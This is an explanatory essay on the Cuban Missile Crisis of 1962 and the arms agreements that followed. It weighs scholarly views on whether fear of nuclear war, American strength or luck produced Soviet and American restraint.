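# The Cuban Missile Crisis and whether a near-miss can produce restraint

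## The crisis of October 1962 and the agreements that followed

The Cuban Missile Crisis was a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union in October 1962 over nuclear missiles that the Soviet Union had secretly placed in Cuba. By the usual count it lasted thirteen days, from 16 October, when President John F. Kennedy learned of the missiles, to 28 October, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw them. Historians broadly agree that the world has never come closer to nuclear war. Within a year the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link between their capitals and, with Britain, signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

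### Why Khrushchev sent the missiles

Fidel Castro's revolution took power in Cuba at the start of 1959, and the United States wanted to remove it. In April 1961 the CIA landed a force of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, but the invasion failed. That November the agency began Operation Mongoose, a covert programme against Castro. American forces also held large exercises in the Caribbean, including one in 1962 in which they practised removing an imaginary dictator named Ortsac, which is Castro spelled backwards. Khrushchev believed more firmly than his own intelligence analysts that a real invasion was coming.

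Khrushchev also had far fewer long-range nuclear weapons than the United States. Many Americans had thought in 1960 that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, and the belief suited him. Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric refuted it in a public speech in October 1961. Robert Norris (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, counted the weapons each side could have used a year later. A large American attack on the Soviet Union would have used about 3,500. The Soviet Union had about 42 intercontinental missiles, no submarine-launched missiles able to reach the United States, and 160 long-range bombers that would have had to get through American and Canadian air defences. A Soviet general later put the American lead in strategic weapons at roughly 17 to 1. Soviet long-range missiles also took hours to fuel, and crews could keep them ready for only a couple of days before the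 fuel corroded the tanks.

Khrushchev did have more than 500 missiles of shorter range, enough to devastate Western Europe. They could not reach the United States from Soviet soil, but some of them could hit Washington from Cuba.

After the Soviet Union launched the first Sputnik satellites in 1957, the United States sent intermediate-range missiles to Europe to reassure its allies: 60 Thors to Britain, 30 Jupiters to Italy and 15 Jupiters to Turkey, which bordered the Soviet Union. The Jupiters were vulnerable and soon obsolete. American officials discussed removing them from Turkey in 1961, but after a hostile summit with Khrushchev in Vienna that June, they decided that a withdrawal might look weak. The first Turkish site became operational in March 1962. The 15 missiles in Turkey made little difference to the balance of forces, but Khrushchev took them as an insult and assumed that if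 he had to live with missiles nearby, Kennedy would too.

In *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, the historian William Morgan (2023) ranks Khrushchev's possible motives for placing missiles in Cuba. Morgan puts defending Cuba and repairing the strategic balance first, but doubts that either would have been enough alone. Morgan ranks the Jupiters lower, along with Khrushchev's need for some kind of success after his farm reforms had failed and his pressure on West Berlin had won him little. Kennedy's advisers at first suspected that the Soviet missiles were a bargaining chip for Berlin. That explanation has nearly vanished from the literature because Khrushchev never raised Berlin during the crisis.

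The defence of Cuba was probably not Khrushchev's only reason for sending missiles. Cuban officials and several of his own aides urged him to announce a defence pact and a conventional arms package openly. More than 40,000 Soviet troops with modern weapons might well have deterred an invasion, while secret missiles aimed at American cities were far more likely to provoke one. It is hard to explain why he chose the missiles unless he also wanted to improve the balance of forces.

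In May 1962 Khrushchev proposed to the Soviet leadership that they put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and only his deputy Anastas Mikoyan openly opposed the idea. The plan called for 36 medium-range missiles and 24 longer-range ones, known as intermediate-range missiles. The first medium-range missiles reached Cuba in September. The intermediate-range missiles were still at sea when the crisis broke and never arrived.

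### Thirteen days

On 14 October a U-2, an American high-altitude spy plane, photographed the sites. National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy told Kennedy on the morning of 16 October, and before noon Kennedy had gathered the advisers later known as the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm. He told them that the missiles had to go, and their first discussions were mostly about bombing.

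Soviet crews were finishing the missile sites while ExComm talked. On 18 October the CIA reported that some medium-range missiles were already operational. That afternoon the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, met Kennedy at the White House and defended the arms shipments to Cuba without mentioning missiles. Kennedy did not reveal that he knew about them.

Opinion in ExComm moved slowly from an air strike towards a naval blockade. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume XI*, published by the State Department, traces the debate day by day. By 20 October, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara favoured the blockade and was already telling Kennedy that a settlement would probably require removing American missiles from southern Europe. Bundy and the Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted the air strike. Kennedy chose the blockade but kept the strike in preparation. On 21 October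 the general in charge of tactical aircraft told him that even a large attack would destroy only 90 to 95 per cent of the missiles. A blockade would kill fewer people and give Khrushchev time to think, and Kennedy could still order the bombing later.

For Khrushchev the crisis began only on the evening of 22 October, when Kennedy sent him a letter and, an hour later, told the American public about the missiles on television. Kennedy announced a "quarantine" of Cuba, a word he preferred because a blockade legally implied a state of war. He also said the United States would answer any nuclear missile fired from Cuba with full retaliation against the Soviet Union.

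Khrushchev replied on 24 October, the day the quarantine took effect, that it was an act of aggression and that his ships would ignore it, but some of them turned back that afternoon. American forces meanwhile went to DEFCON 2. According to the Office of the Historian's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, this meant that war involving the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers and missiles, was imminent.

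The quarantine could keep new missiles out but could not remove those already on the island. By 26 October Kennedy was telling ExComm that only an attack seemed likely to get them out, though he wanted to give diplomacy a little longer. That evening he received a long, emotional letter from Khrushchev, who suggested that if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, the Soviet weapons would no longer be needed there.

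Saturday 27 October was the worst day of the crisis. That morning Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter, in which Khrushchev also wanted the missiles out of Turkey. ExComm took the change of tone as a sign that colleagues had overruled him. Scholars now think Khrushchev wrote both letters and, between them, read a column by the American journalist Walter Lippmann proposing such a trade.

While ExComm argued over which letter to answer, a Soviet missile crew shot down a U-2 over eastern Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. A general in Cuba had approved the launch without asking Khrushchev, who had forbidden his forces to shoot at U-2s. Nobody in Washington could explain why Moscow would order an attack while making an offer. Kennedy had said earlier that he would answer a shootdown by attacking the missile battery responsible, but he held back.

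In Moscow, Khrushchev had news of both the shootdown and a message from Castro, who expected an American landing and wanted the Soviet Union to respond to one with a full nuclear strike. Morgan thinks the two events together made Khrushchev more determined to close the deal.

Most of ExComm wanted to accept the first letter and ignore the second. Kennedy kept returning to the Jupiter missiles in Turkey, whose removal he thought a small concession. That evening he sent Khrushchev a formal reply that did not mention the Jupiters. After the full committee had broken up, he and a handful of advisers agreed that his brother Robert, the Attorney General, would privately offer their removal to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that an answer was needed the next day. On Sunday 28 October Khrushchev announced that he had ordered his officers to dismantle the missiles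 in Cuba, crate them and ship them home.

### The terms, public and secret

Kennedy set out the public bargain in his letter of October 27, the *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (1962). The Soviet Union would remove its offensive weapons from Cuba under United Nations supervision and would send no more. Once the United Nations had arrangements in place to ensure this, the United States would lift the quarantine and give assurances against an invasion.

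The secret part concerned Turkey. According to Dobrynin's cable to Moscow that night, which the National Security Archive has published in translation, Robert Kennedy promised that the President was ready to agree to remove the bases there, but would need four or five months. He said the President could not discuss this in public, because the missiles were formally there by a NATO decision and an open trade would split the alliance.

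American officials maintained for decades that they had only told the Soviets about existing plans to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey, and that the removal was not part of a bargain. The documents contradict them. On 28 October, in a private *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), Khrushchev wrote that his public acceptance took the promise on Turkey into account. Robert Kennedy handed the letter back to Dobrynin on 30 October, saying that his brother would keep his word but wanted nothing on paper. Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's speechwriter, edited Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis for publication in 1969, and admitted twenty years later that he had cut a "very explicit" statement that the Jupiters were part of the deal. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State in 1962, recalled that President Kennedy had also approved a plan for the United Nations to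 propose the trade publicly if the private offer failed.

Oddly, the two sides carried out only the unwritten half of the settlement more or less as agreed. The Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963. According to another collection from the National Security Archive, the State Department told its embassies in Ankara and Rome to give press photographers no official help, in case people compared the removal with that of the missiles from Cuba.

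The public half of the deal never became a formal agreement. Castro refused to let inspectors in, so American warships pulled alongside the departing Soviet freighters and photographed the missiles on deck. Kennedy then insisted that the Soviet IL-28 bombers go as well, and lifted the quarantine on 20 November only after Khrushchev agreed. Without inspections, Kennedy refused to sign a pledge not to invade Cuba and offered only conditional assurances. The negotiators in New York gave up, and the two governments settled for a joint letter telling the UN Secretary-General that they could not agree. In June 1963 Kennedy approved an intensified covert programme against Castro.

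### The agreements of 1963 to 1972

Both leaders had looked beyond Cuba while the crisis was still going on. In his second offer, the *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*, Khrushchev wrote that a settlement could make it easier to ban nuclear tests, on which the two sides were already close. Kennedy replied that he was very interested in halting the arms race. The main agreements of the next ten years were these:

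- 20 June 1963: the hotline. American and Soviet representatives in Geneva agreed to set up a direct link between the two capitals for emergencies. The Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* describes it as a pair of telegraph circuits, one by transatlantic cable and one by radio. Many accounts wrongly call it a telephone.
- 5 August 1963: the test ban. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They could go on testing underground as long as no radioactive debris crossed their borders. The treaty took effect on 10 October, as the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* records.
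- 1 July 1968: the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. States with nuclear weapons promised not to help others get them, and, as Kimball (2018), in *THE NPT AT 50*, puts it, the other signatories "permanently forswear the pursuit of such weapons".
- 26 May 1972: the first strategic arms agreements, known together as SALT I. One was the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each side 200 interceptors (later 100) against incoming missiles. The other capped the number of long-range missiles on land and in submarines. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the limits.

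The crisis did not necessarily cause the agreements that followed it. Talks on a test ban, for example, had begun in 1955. The limits were not permanent either. Masters and Baumgartner note in *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control* that the last treaty restricting Washington's and Moscow's nuclear arsenals has now expired.

### Near-misses and restraint

Discussing causes requires defining three terms. A *near-miss* is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, because of chance or a late intervention. The invasion of Cuba that American generals were preparing is an example, since the landing force would have met short-range nuclear weapons that nobody in Washington knew were there. A *felt near-miss* is one that decision-makers knew about and feared while it was happening. An example is the evening of 27 October, when a pilot was dead, the missiles were nearly ready and both leaders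 feared they were losing control of events. A *realised disaster* is an event that harmed people. In 1954, for example, American scientists badly misjudged the power of a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo, and its fallout injured many people in the Marshall Islands.

Restraint also comes in two kinds, and a government can show one without the other. *Crisis restraint* means avoiding direct confrontations and behaving cautiously when they occur. Kennedy showed it when he chose not to attack the missile battery after Anderson's death. *Arms restraint* means accepting limits on testing, building or deploying weapons, and the test ban is the clearest example. *Arms control* is broader and covers any agreement between rivals that limits weapons or reduces the risk of their use, without abolishing them. The hotline was therefore arms control but not arms restraint, because neither side gave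 up any weapons or tests.

The United States and the Soviet Union showed some of both kinds of restraint after October 1962, although the crisis had not led to nuclear war. Did fear during the crisis cause that restraint, and can fear have that effect without a disaster?

There are three main answers. The first is that fear led to restraint. Kennedy and Khrushchev were so alarmed by how close they had come to war that they began limiting their rivalry, and the political scientist Graham Allison dates the beginning of arms control from that change of mind in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (2022). The second is that Khrushchev "blinked" because the United States was stronger and stood firm. Kennedy helped plant this version in the press while hiding the Jupiter deal, as the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) documents. The third is that the crisis ended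 peacefully through luck. The two leaders had less control over events than either of the other explanations implies, so the outcome is poor evidence that fear or strength would produce the same result again.

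## The view that fear taught both leaders restraint

On this account, Kennedy and Khrushchev came so close to a war neither of them wanted that they behaved differently for the rest of their time in power. This is close to the official American memory of the crisis. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* says both men realised how near they had come to nuclear war and then tried to reduce tensions. A writer in the National Archives' Prologue Magazine argued that the same realisation shaped Cold War behaviour for the next 27 years.

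This view is right only if both leaders were afraid and their fear changed what they did later. There is very good evidence that they were afraid. It is harder to show that this affected their later conduct, mainly because Khrushchev had dreaded nuclear war for years before he sent missiles to Cuba.

### What the leaders wrote and said

Khrushchev's emotional letter of 26 October, *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), is mostly about losing control. He told Kennedy that he had been through two wars and that neither of them would be able to stop this one once it began. He compared the crisis to a rope in which Kennedy had tied "the knot of war". The harder the two governments pulled on the ends, the tighter the knot would get, until even the man who tied it could not undo it and someone would have to cut it. He also warned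 that states without wisdom would eventually clash "like blind moles, and then reciprocal extermination will begin".

Khrushchev was bargaining in this letter, so it is not entirely reliable evidence of his fear. He wanted Kennedy to call off the quarantine and promise not to invade Cuba, and a vivid description of war supported those demands whether or not he was afraid. He also insisted that the missiles were purely defensive and that if Kennedy wanted war, the Soviet Union would accept the challenge.

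Khrushchev's words and actions out of Kennedy's hearing are better evidence than what he told Kennedy. *MAD, not Marx* (Craig and Radchenko, 2018) uses Soviet archives to follow him through the week. After Kennedy announced the quarantine, Khrushchev repeated an order to the Soviet commander in Cuba not to use nuclear weapons without permission from Moscow. On 25 October he told the Presidium, the small committee at the top of the Soviet Communist Party, that there was no benefit in fighting and that "the future depends not on Cuba but on our country". The next day he complained to an Iranian diplomat that everyone was sleeping on a powder keg. When he accepted Kennedy's terms on 28 October, he worried that a delay might start a war, so he broke with diplomatic custom and had the letter read out on open radio, which is how Castro learned of the deal.

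Khrushchev was also appalled by Castro's appeal for a nuclear strike. "What is this – temporary madness or the absence of brains?" he asked in a note he dictated on 30 October. The same day he told the Czechoslovak leader, Antonin Novotny, that only someone who was blinded by passion or didn't understand what nuclear war meant could talk as Castro had.

Kennedy left fewer private statements of this kind. In the best known, which Theodore Sorensen reported in his 1965 biography, Kennedy recalled that the chance of the Soviets going all the way to war had seemed to him "between one out of three and even". Nobody can check whether he would have given the same figure on 27 October, but it fits his reply to Khrushchev the next day. In the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962), he said that events had been approaching a point where they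 could have become "unmanageable". Like Khrushchev, he seems to have worried less about a deliberate attack than about a war that neither of them had chosen.

Both men then quickly turned to arms control. On 27 October Kennedy still refused to mix the subjects, warning that linking Cuba to wider questions of European and world security would make the crisis worse. A day later he widened the discussion himself. In the exchange quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Khrushchev wanted to keep discussing a ban on nuclear weapons and general disarmament. Kennedy answered that they might make real progress "as we step back from danger", and gave priority to discussing a test ban and the spread of nuclear weapons.

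In another private letter, on 30 October, Khrushchev argued that some good had come of the crisis because people now had a more tangible sense of what thermonuclear war would be. He proposed finishing the test ban and signing a non-aggression treaty between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. According to a note printed with Kennedy's reply, Khrushchev wrote again on 19 December that, with the Cuban crisis over, the two governments could settle "a far simpler question", the end of nuclear tests.

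These letters are the best documentary support for the fear account, because the two leaders drew the connection themselves within hours of the danger passing. But Khrushchev had been proposing disarmament for years, and on 26 October he reminded Kennedy that he had once asked the United Nations to disband all armies. The letters alone therefore cannot establish whether fear changed anything, which requires comparing his conduct before and after October 1962.

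### Cohen's model of fear and learning

The political scientist Michael Cohen has made that comparison most fully. He asks why several new nuclear powers behaved recklessly for a few years and then stopped. In his view, their leaders first learned the wrong lesson from experience and then learned the right one through terror. He calls this the availability, learning and fear model. The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples of it come to mind.

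The account below combines Cohen's 2012 thesis, *Nuclear proliferation and the use of force*, with his later articles. It applies to states that have just acquired nuclear weapons and want to change their position in the world, for example by taking territory.

1. The leader assumes that because nuclear weapons are enormously destructive, they must also be enormously useful for coercion, meaning threats that force a rival to give something up.
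2. The leader makes a nuclear threat. If the rival then backs down, the leader gives the threat the credit, even when the rival had other reasons.
3. The leader remembers the threats easily and the other circumstances poorly, and so overestimates the chance that the next threat will work. The threats become bolder.
4. Eventually a rival resists, and the two states find themselves in a nuclear crisis. The leader comes to expect nuclear war within hours or days.
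5. Afterwards the leader thinks accidental escalation much more likely than before and makes fewer nuclear threats. The caution also spreads to parts of foreign policy that have no logical connection with the crisis.

In *Fear and Learning in Tehran* (2015), Cohen uses "fear" to mean a leader's belief that destruction is about to happen. Cohen argues that a healthy respect for nuclear weapons is not enough, and neither is any amount of reading about them. A leader can feel they had a near-miss without meeting this condition.

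The second condition is that leaders must believe they have some, but not complete, control over whether war happens. Popular versions of the argument tend to leave this out. Cohen takes it from experiments by psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner, who frightened people with pictures of things like snakes and the September 11 attacks. Frightened people took fewer risks if they thought they had some control over the source of the fear. Fear made much less difference if they thought they had no control or complete control.

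In *North Korea, Nuclear Weapons, and No Good Options* (2013), Cohen concludes from this that a leader who expects an attack and sees no way to prevent it may use nuclear weapons in a last attempt to save the regime or hurt the enemy. So fear does not by itself produce restraint. In October 1962, it helped that Kennedy could still delay the air strike and Khrushchev could still turn ships around and offer terms.

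Ethics rules require the fear in these laboratory experiments to wear off within hours, and probably minutes, but Cohen's argument requires an effect on leaders that lasts for years. He argues that the fear of imminent nuclear war must be far stronger than the fear caused by a photograph of a snake, which is surely right. That makes a lasting effect plausible, but the experiments cannot show it, so he has to rely on the historical cases.

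### The Soviet case, 1956 to 1963

Cohen developed the argument in a 2017 book, *When Proliferation Causes Peace*, where he tests his model against two others in which leaders learn rationally and fear has no special role. Kang's review of the book describes both. One comes from the work of Kenneth Waltz, who held that nuclear weapons make states cautious. In this model, a new nuclear power looks at what happened to earlier ones and behaves carefully from the start. The other is a signalling model, in which a leader makes threats to show resolve and stops when the opponent proves its own resolve by making a sacrifice.

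The models differ mainly on when a leader shows restraint. In Waltz's model, the leader is cautious throughout. In the signalling model, the leader stops at the first firm and costly response, and in Cohen's, the leader carries on until the prospect of war becomes terrifying.

Khrushchev was not cautious at first. During the Suez crisis of November 1956, when Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt, the Soviet government sent London and Paris letters hinting at a missile attack. The threat was a bluff, and Craig and Radchenko point out that the invasion failed for unrelated reasons. Khrushchev believed that he had forced the British and French out, and was annoyed when the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, disagreed. The episode closely fits the second step in Cohen's model. Khrushchev's son Sergei later said his father had learned that "the mere mention of nuclear-armed missiles had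 a powerful effect".

In November 1958, Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to take their troops out of West Berlin, which lay deep inside communist East Germany. He told colleagues more than once that the risk of a general war over Berlin was about five per cent. The troops stayed. He revived the ultimatum after meeting Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961, but the troops still did not leave. In 1962 he sent missiles to Cuba.

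Khrushchev's challenges stopped after October 1962. According to Cohen, he did not try to put missiles back in Cuba, and he put up with the Western presence in Berlin that he had called intolerable. He also made concessions in the stalled test-ban talks and settled for milder communist revolutions in Iraq and Laos. Cohen searched Soviet archival material and the historical literature for signs that Khrushchev had feared imminent nuclear war before 24 October 1962, but found none.

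If this view is right, both rational models fail. Waltz's cannot account for the years of threats, and the signalling model cannot explain why Khrushchev challenged the West again after it had stood firm over Berlin. Cohen also rejects explanations from military power and domestic politics. Kennedy could not physically have prevented another Berlin ultimatum or another attempt to ship missiles, and the balance of forces hardly changed when the challenges ended. Khrushchev was at the height of his power in his most dangerous years, so he was not acting out of political weakness.

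Cohen finds the same pattern in Pakistan after 2002 and in China, where Mao Zedong feared a Soviet nuclear strike in 1969 after border clashes and did not challenge Soviet positions along the border again.

### Khrushchev was afraid before 1962

Craig and Radchenko give a different account of Khrushchev. In 1954 the physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues sent him an article explaining that large-scale use of nuclear weapons would annihilate the countries at war. When Khrushchev phoned to ask about it, Kurchatov said the article understated the problem. Khrushchev later recalled that he could not sleep for several days, until he became convinced that "we could never possibly use these weapons".

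Khrushchev took longer to acknowledge the danger of nuclear war publicly. Georgii Malenkov, then prime minister, had already said that nuclear war could destroy civilisation, and Khrushchev helped use the remark to bring him down in January 1955. But after the Soviet Union tested a true hydrogen bomb that November, Khrushchev adopted much the same position. In a speech in February 1956 he argued that the choice was between peaceful coexistence and the most destructive war in history.

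Craig and Radchenko use this dread to explain how Khrushchev behaved whenever a crisis became serious. He began retreating from his first Berlin ultimatum almost as soon as he issued it. In January 1959 he sent Mikoyan to Washington to say it was "not an ultimatum", and in February he told the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that the deadline had no particular significance. In 1961 he let the East Germans wall off West Berlin, which stopped their citizens from leaving without requiring him to expel Western troops. On 8 January 1962 he told the Presidium that the wall had taken the bone out of his throat and put it in the West's. Craig and Radchenko conclude that by then he was content with the situation in Berlin.

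That was nine months before the missile crisis, and it weakens Cohen's case. Khrushchev's acceptance of West Berlin is one of the main changes that Cohen attributes to the fear of October 1962. If Khrushchev had already accepted it in January 1962, something else must have persuaded him. Cohen can partly answer this, because Khrushchev went on talking about a German peace treaty until January 1963, and Cohen believes that he still had Berlin in mind when he sent missiles to Cuba. Khrushchev's silence about the city during the crisis counts against that reading but does not rule it out. Craig and Radchenko acknowledge that historians still debate why he sent the missiles.

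Craig and Radchenko and Cohen are partly explaining different things, so it would be too quick to conclude that Craig and Radchenko are right and Cohen is wrong. A general dread of nuclear war explains well how Khrushchev ended crises, but not why he started them. He sent the missiles to Cuba eight years after Kurchatov's article kept him awake. Long before October 1962, he was already cautious once a confrontation had begun. Afterwards, he seems to have been less willing to start one.

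But Khrushchev's record after the crisis is short, because his colleagues removed him two years later, in October 1964. He had earlier waited about two years between backing away from his first Berlin ultimatum and reviving it, so two quiet years are not strong evidence that he had changed permanently. His successors provide better evidence, since they did not return to ultimatums over Berlin either. Cohen expects this, arguing that a leader's successors have usually lived through the same fear.

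### Fear or failure

Khrushchev may also have stopped because coercion had not worked. By November 1962 he had repeatedly threatened the West over Berlin without getting any Western troops to leave the city, and he had just publicly withdrawn his missiles from Cuba. Even a leader who felt no fear might have concluded, correctly, that such threats were unlikely to work. Cohen himself cites a study by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann of coercive threats between 1918 and 2001, in which nuclear threats of this kind succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, less often than conventional ones.

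Cohen replies that failure had not taught Khrushchev this in 1959 or 1961. That is reasonable, but Cuba was a much bigger failure than Berlin. He could let a Berlin deadline slip and pretend that it had never mattered, but he had to remove the missiles from Cuba while American warships photographed them. The American response was also much more forceful, with a blockade, an invasion force and bombers on high alert. A defender of the signalling model could say that Khrushchev had finally received a signal he could not misread.

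Khrushchev faced a humiliating failure, an unmistakable show of American resolve and the fear of imminent war in the same week, so his case alone cannot show which mattered most. Adding the cases of China and Pakistan is of limited help, because Mao and the Pakistani president, Pervez Musharraf, were also facing a strong military response when they became afraid.

Kang also criticizes the book's small number of cases, and says Cohen never explains how an opponent's actions create fear in a leader's mind. Leaders learn that war is close from intelligence services, armed forces, media and allies, and Kang thinks Cohen neglects their role. This gap matters because a leader with poor information could go through a near-miss without becoming afraid.

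Cohen admits that fear is hard to measure. Some of his evidence is close to the event, including a remark to the Presidium, "We started out and then got afraid", and Khrushchev's admission to Novotny on 30 October that they had been "truly on the verge of war". Other evidence is more doubtful. In December Khrushchev said that of course he had been scared, and that he was glad of his fear if it had helped prevent a war. By then he had a retreat to justify, and crediting it to a sane fear of war was more flattering than admitting defeat.

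Kennedy does not fit the model well. He led an established nuclear power that was defending its position, so he had no early recklessness to unlearn, though Cohen does discuss him in a later chapter. His letters and his conciliatory speech at American University in June 1963 suggest that the crisis affected how he dealt with Moscow. Cohen argues that frightened leaders avoid whatever they think might take them back to the brink, but that June Kennedy also approved an intensified covert programme against Castro. Covert attacks on Cuba had helped cause the crisis, and he returned to them within eight months.

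### New means or new ends

The political scientist Joseph Nye wrote a 1987 article on nuclear learning, meaning how experience with nuclear weapons changes leaders' beliefs and policy. He distinguished simple learning, in which leaders find better means to the goals they already have, from complex learning, in which they revise the goals themselves.

Most of what Khrushchev learned from the crisis looks like simple learning. Craig and Radchenko argue that he sent the missiles largely because he wanted the United States to treat the Soviet Union as an equal, and thought it unfair that the Americans could have bases on his borders when he could not have one near theirs. In the letter of 19 December he still wanted relations "on the basis of complete equality", but he now proposed to achieve this through negotiation and mutual concessions.

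In the 1950s, Khrushchev had given up a more fundamental belief, Stalin's doctrine that war between the great powers was inevitable as long as imperialism survived. He changed his mind after reading what physicists wrote and seeing the results of Soviet bomb tests, not after a near-miss. This counts against the idea that leaders can learn about nuclear danger only by coming close to war.

On the other hand, Khrushchev's understanding of how terrible nuclear weapons were did little to make him limit them before the crisis. He became interested in cutting forces at the end of the 1950s because he thought he already had enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and he wanted to spend less on soldiers and more on the economy. In December 1959 he proposed cutting at least a million men from the armed forces, and in February 1960 he told the Presidium that the Soviet Union should offer to destroy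 its missiles. That effort collapsed in May after his air defences shot down an American U-2 over Soviet territory and President Eisenhower refused to apologise. The next year, dreading nuclear war as much as ever, he resumed nuclear testing and set off a 50-megaton bomb, the largest in history, mainly to recover some prestige after Berlin. Whether the missile crisis made him more willing to limit nuclear weapons depends on the history of the test ban.

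If fear did make the difference, as Cohen argues, it only had to affect the few people who could order an attack or call one off. In the Soviet Union, almost nobody else had the information to be afraid. When an American magazine ran an article in 1953 on what a hydrogen bomb would do, the Soviet authorities stamped a translation top secret and sent it to 23 officials. Restraint that depends on so few people's memories may not outlast them. Kennedy died in November 1963, and Khrushchev was out of office eleven months later. Cohen can point to colleagues who had also been through the crisis, but the writer in Prologue Magazine observed that later generations never became emotionally engaged with what might have happened.

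## The view that strength was the lesson, and the arms build-up after 1962

One can accept that Khrushchev was frightened in October 1962 and still credit American strength for his retreat. On this view, he was frightened because the United States could have destroyed his country and had overwhelming forces around Cuba, and he retreated because Kennedy convinced him that it might use them. A related view, associated with Kenneth Waltz, is that both sides stopped short of war because each could do the other terrible harm with nuclear weapons, and that it made little difference which side had more of them.

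If nuclear superiority settled the crisis, a government should want a bigger arsenal than its rival's, but if the ability to hit back was enough, most of a large arsenal is a waste of money. Soviet leaders behaved after 1962 as if superiority had settled it, and the combined American and Soviet arsenals grew for more than twenty years.

### The case for superiority

Peter Rodman, a former aide to Henry Kissinger, argued in Commentary's *The Missiles of October* (1982) that the United States "could not possibly have failed" because of its military superiority. It had a large lead in long-range nuclear weapons, as well as the ships, aircraft and troops to blockade Cuba, bomb the missile sites or invade. A country that is losing a conventional fight can normally threaten to go nuclear, but the Soviet Union faced annihilation in a nuclear war.

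Kennedy's officials preferred to credit American superiority in conventional rather than nuclear forces. McGeorge Bundy said in Boston in the spring of 1963 that the forces in the Caribbean had mattered more than the strategic nuclear balance. Robert McNamara told NATO ministers that non-nuclear forces had been the sword and nuclear forces the shield. Both men had a reason to say so, because the administration was trying to persuade its European allies to rely less on the threat of all-out nuclear war. Charles de Gaulle, who disliked that policy, drew the opposite conclusion from the crisis. By April 1964 Bundy had settled for saying that every kind of military strength had been relevant.

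In *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, Jerome Kahan and Anne Long (1972) argued that American nuclear and conventional strength worked together. American nuclear forces offset the Soviet ones, so Khrushchev could have stopped a conventional attack on Cuba only by starting a nuclear war in which his country would suffer far more than the United States. Kahan and Long doubted that equal nuclear forces would have led Kennedy to let the missiles stay or Khrushchev to risk war to keep them. But they thought Kennedy would have been slower to threaten an air strike and quicker to negotiate.

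In Berlin in 1961, the United States had much the same nuclear lead as in 1962, but, as Morgan points out, Soviet and East German troops heavily outnumbered the American garrison in the city. Khrushchev got his wall but no Western withdrawal. In Cuba, where the Americans were stronger in both nuclear and conventional forces, he had to withdraw his missiles. This suggests that local forces made a large difference, although the two cases differ in other ways. Joseph Nye, writing in The Moscow Times (2012), noted that the United States had more at stake in a neighbouring island than the Soviet Union did.

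The political scientist Matthew Kroenig has turned the argument into a general theory, which Preble and Ruiz (2026) describe and attack in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*. Kroenig treats a nuclear crisis as a contest in taking risks. The state with the stronger arsenal expects to lose less in a war, so it will accept a higher risk of one, and it wins as long as the crisis does not end in disaster. His theory requires only that a nuclear war be noticeably less bad for the stronger side than for the weaker one, even if it would badly damage both, and he thinks this is often the case.

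Preble and Ruiz collect several objections from other scholars. Charles Glaser argues that once tens of nuclear weapons have hit major cities, further differences in damage are largely illusory, because the usual estimates leave out fire, fallout and the collapse of society. Todd Sechser argues that if the size of the arsenals determined which government was more resolved, both could work out in advance who would give way, and there would be no crisis. That objection is stronger against the theory in general than against its use for Cuba, where Khrushchev was trying to change the balance before Kennedy noticed.

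Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear threats are a poor way to coerce even opponents without nuclear weapons. Nuclear states succeeded in 16 per cent of their attempts to coerce such opponents, compared with 33 per cent for states without nuclear weapons. This is evidence against the view that nuclear superiority reliably extracts concessions, but it is not conclusive, since nuclear states may make harder demands.

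The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined the same question for Cuba in *Influence of nuclear weapons in the Cuban missile crisis* (1985), asking whether American nuclear superiority had played no role, a deciding role or a balancing one. He concluded that the strategic balance did matter in 1962 and that nuclear forces can have political influence, but that this reveals little about the basic issues of nuclear policy. He also described historical work on the crisis as still at an early stage, and most of the Soviet evidence has appeared since then.

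Some of that evidence helps the case for strength. Khrushchev offered to retreat before he had asked for the Jupiter missiles to be removed. The trade is better evidence about Kennedy, who was willing to make a concession for a quick settlement despite his military advantage.

### Deterrence without superiority

Waltz and those who agree with him would expect that willingness. They hold that once a state can retaliate after being attacked, a small nuclear force restrains its enemies about as well as a large one, even if leaders do not believe the theory. In *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution!*, a recent defence of this position, d'Ambruoso argues that the closer a nuclear crisis comes to war, the harder leaders look for a way out, even an embarrassing one.

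Kennedy's remarks suggest that a small force had deterred him. On the first evening of the crisis he asked his advisers what difference the missiles in Cuba made, since "they've got enough to blow us up now anyway". He later told McNamara that the missiles in Cuba alone "would have been a substantial deterrent to me". Preble and Ruiz rest much of their argument on these remarks. *At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021), which traces the reasoning of leading ExComm members, similarly finds that the possibility of nuclear retaliation was a crucial predictor of American policy choices.

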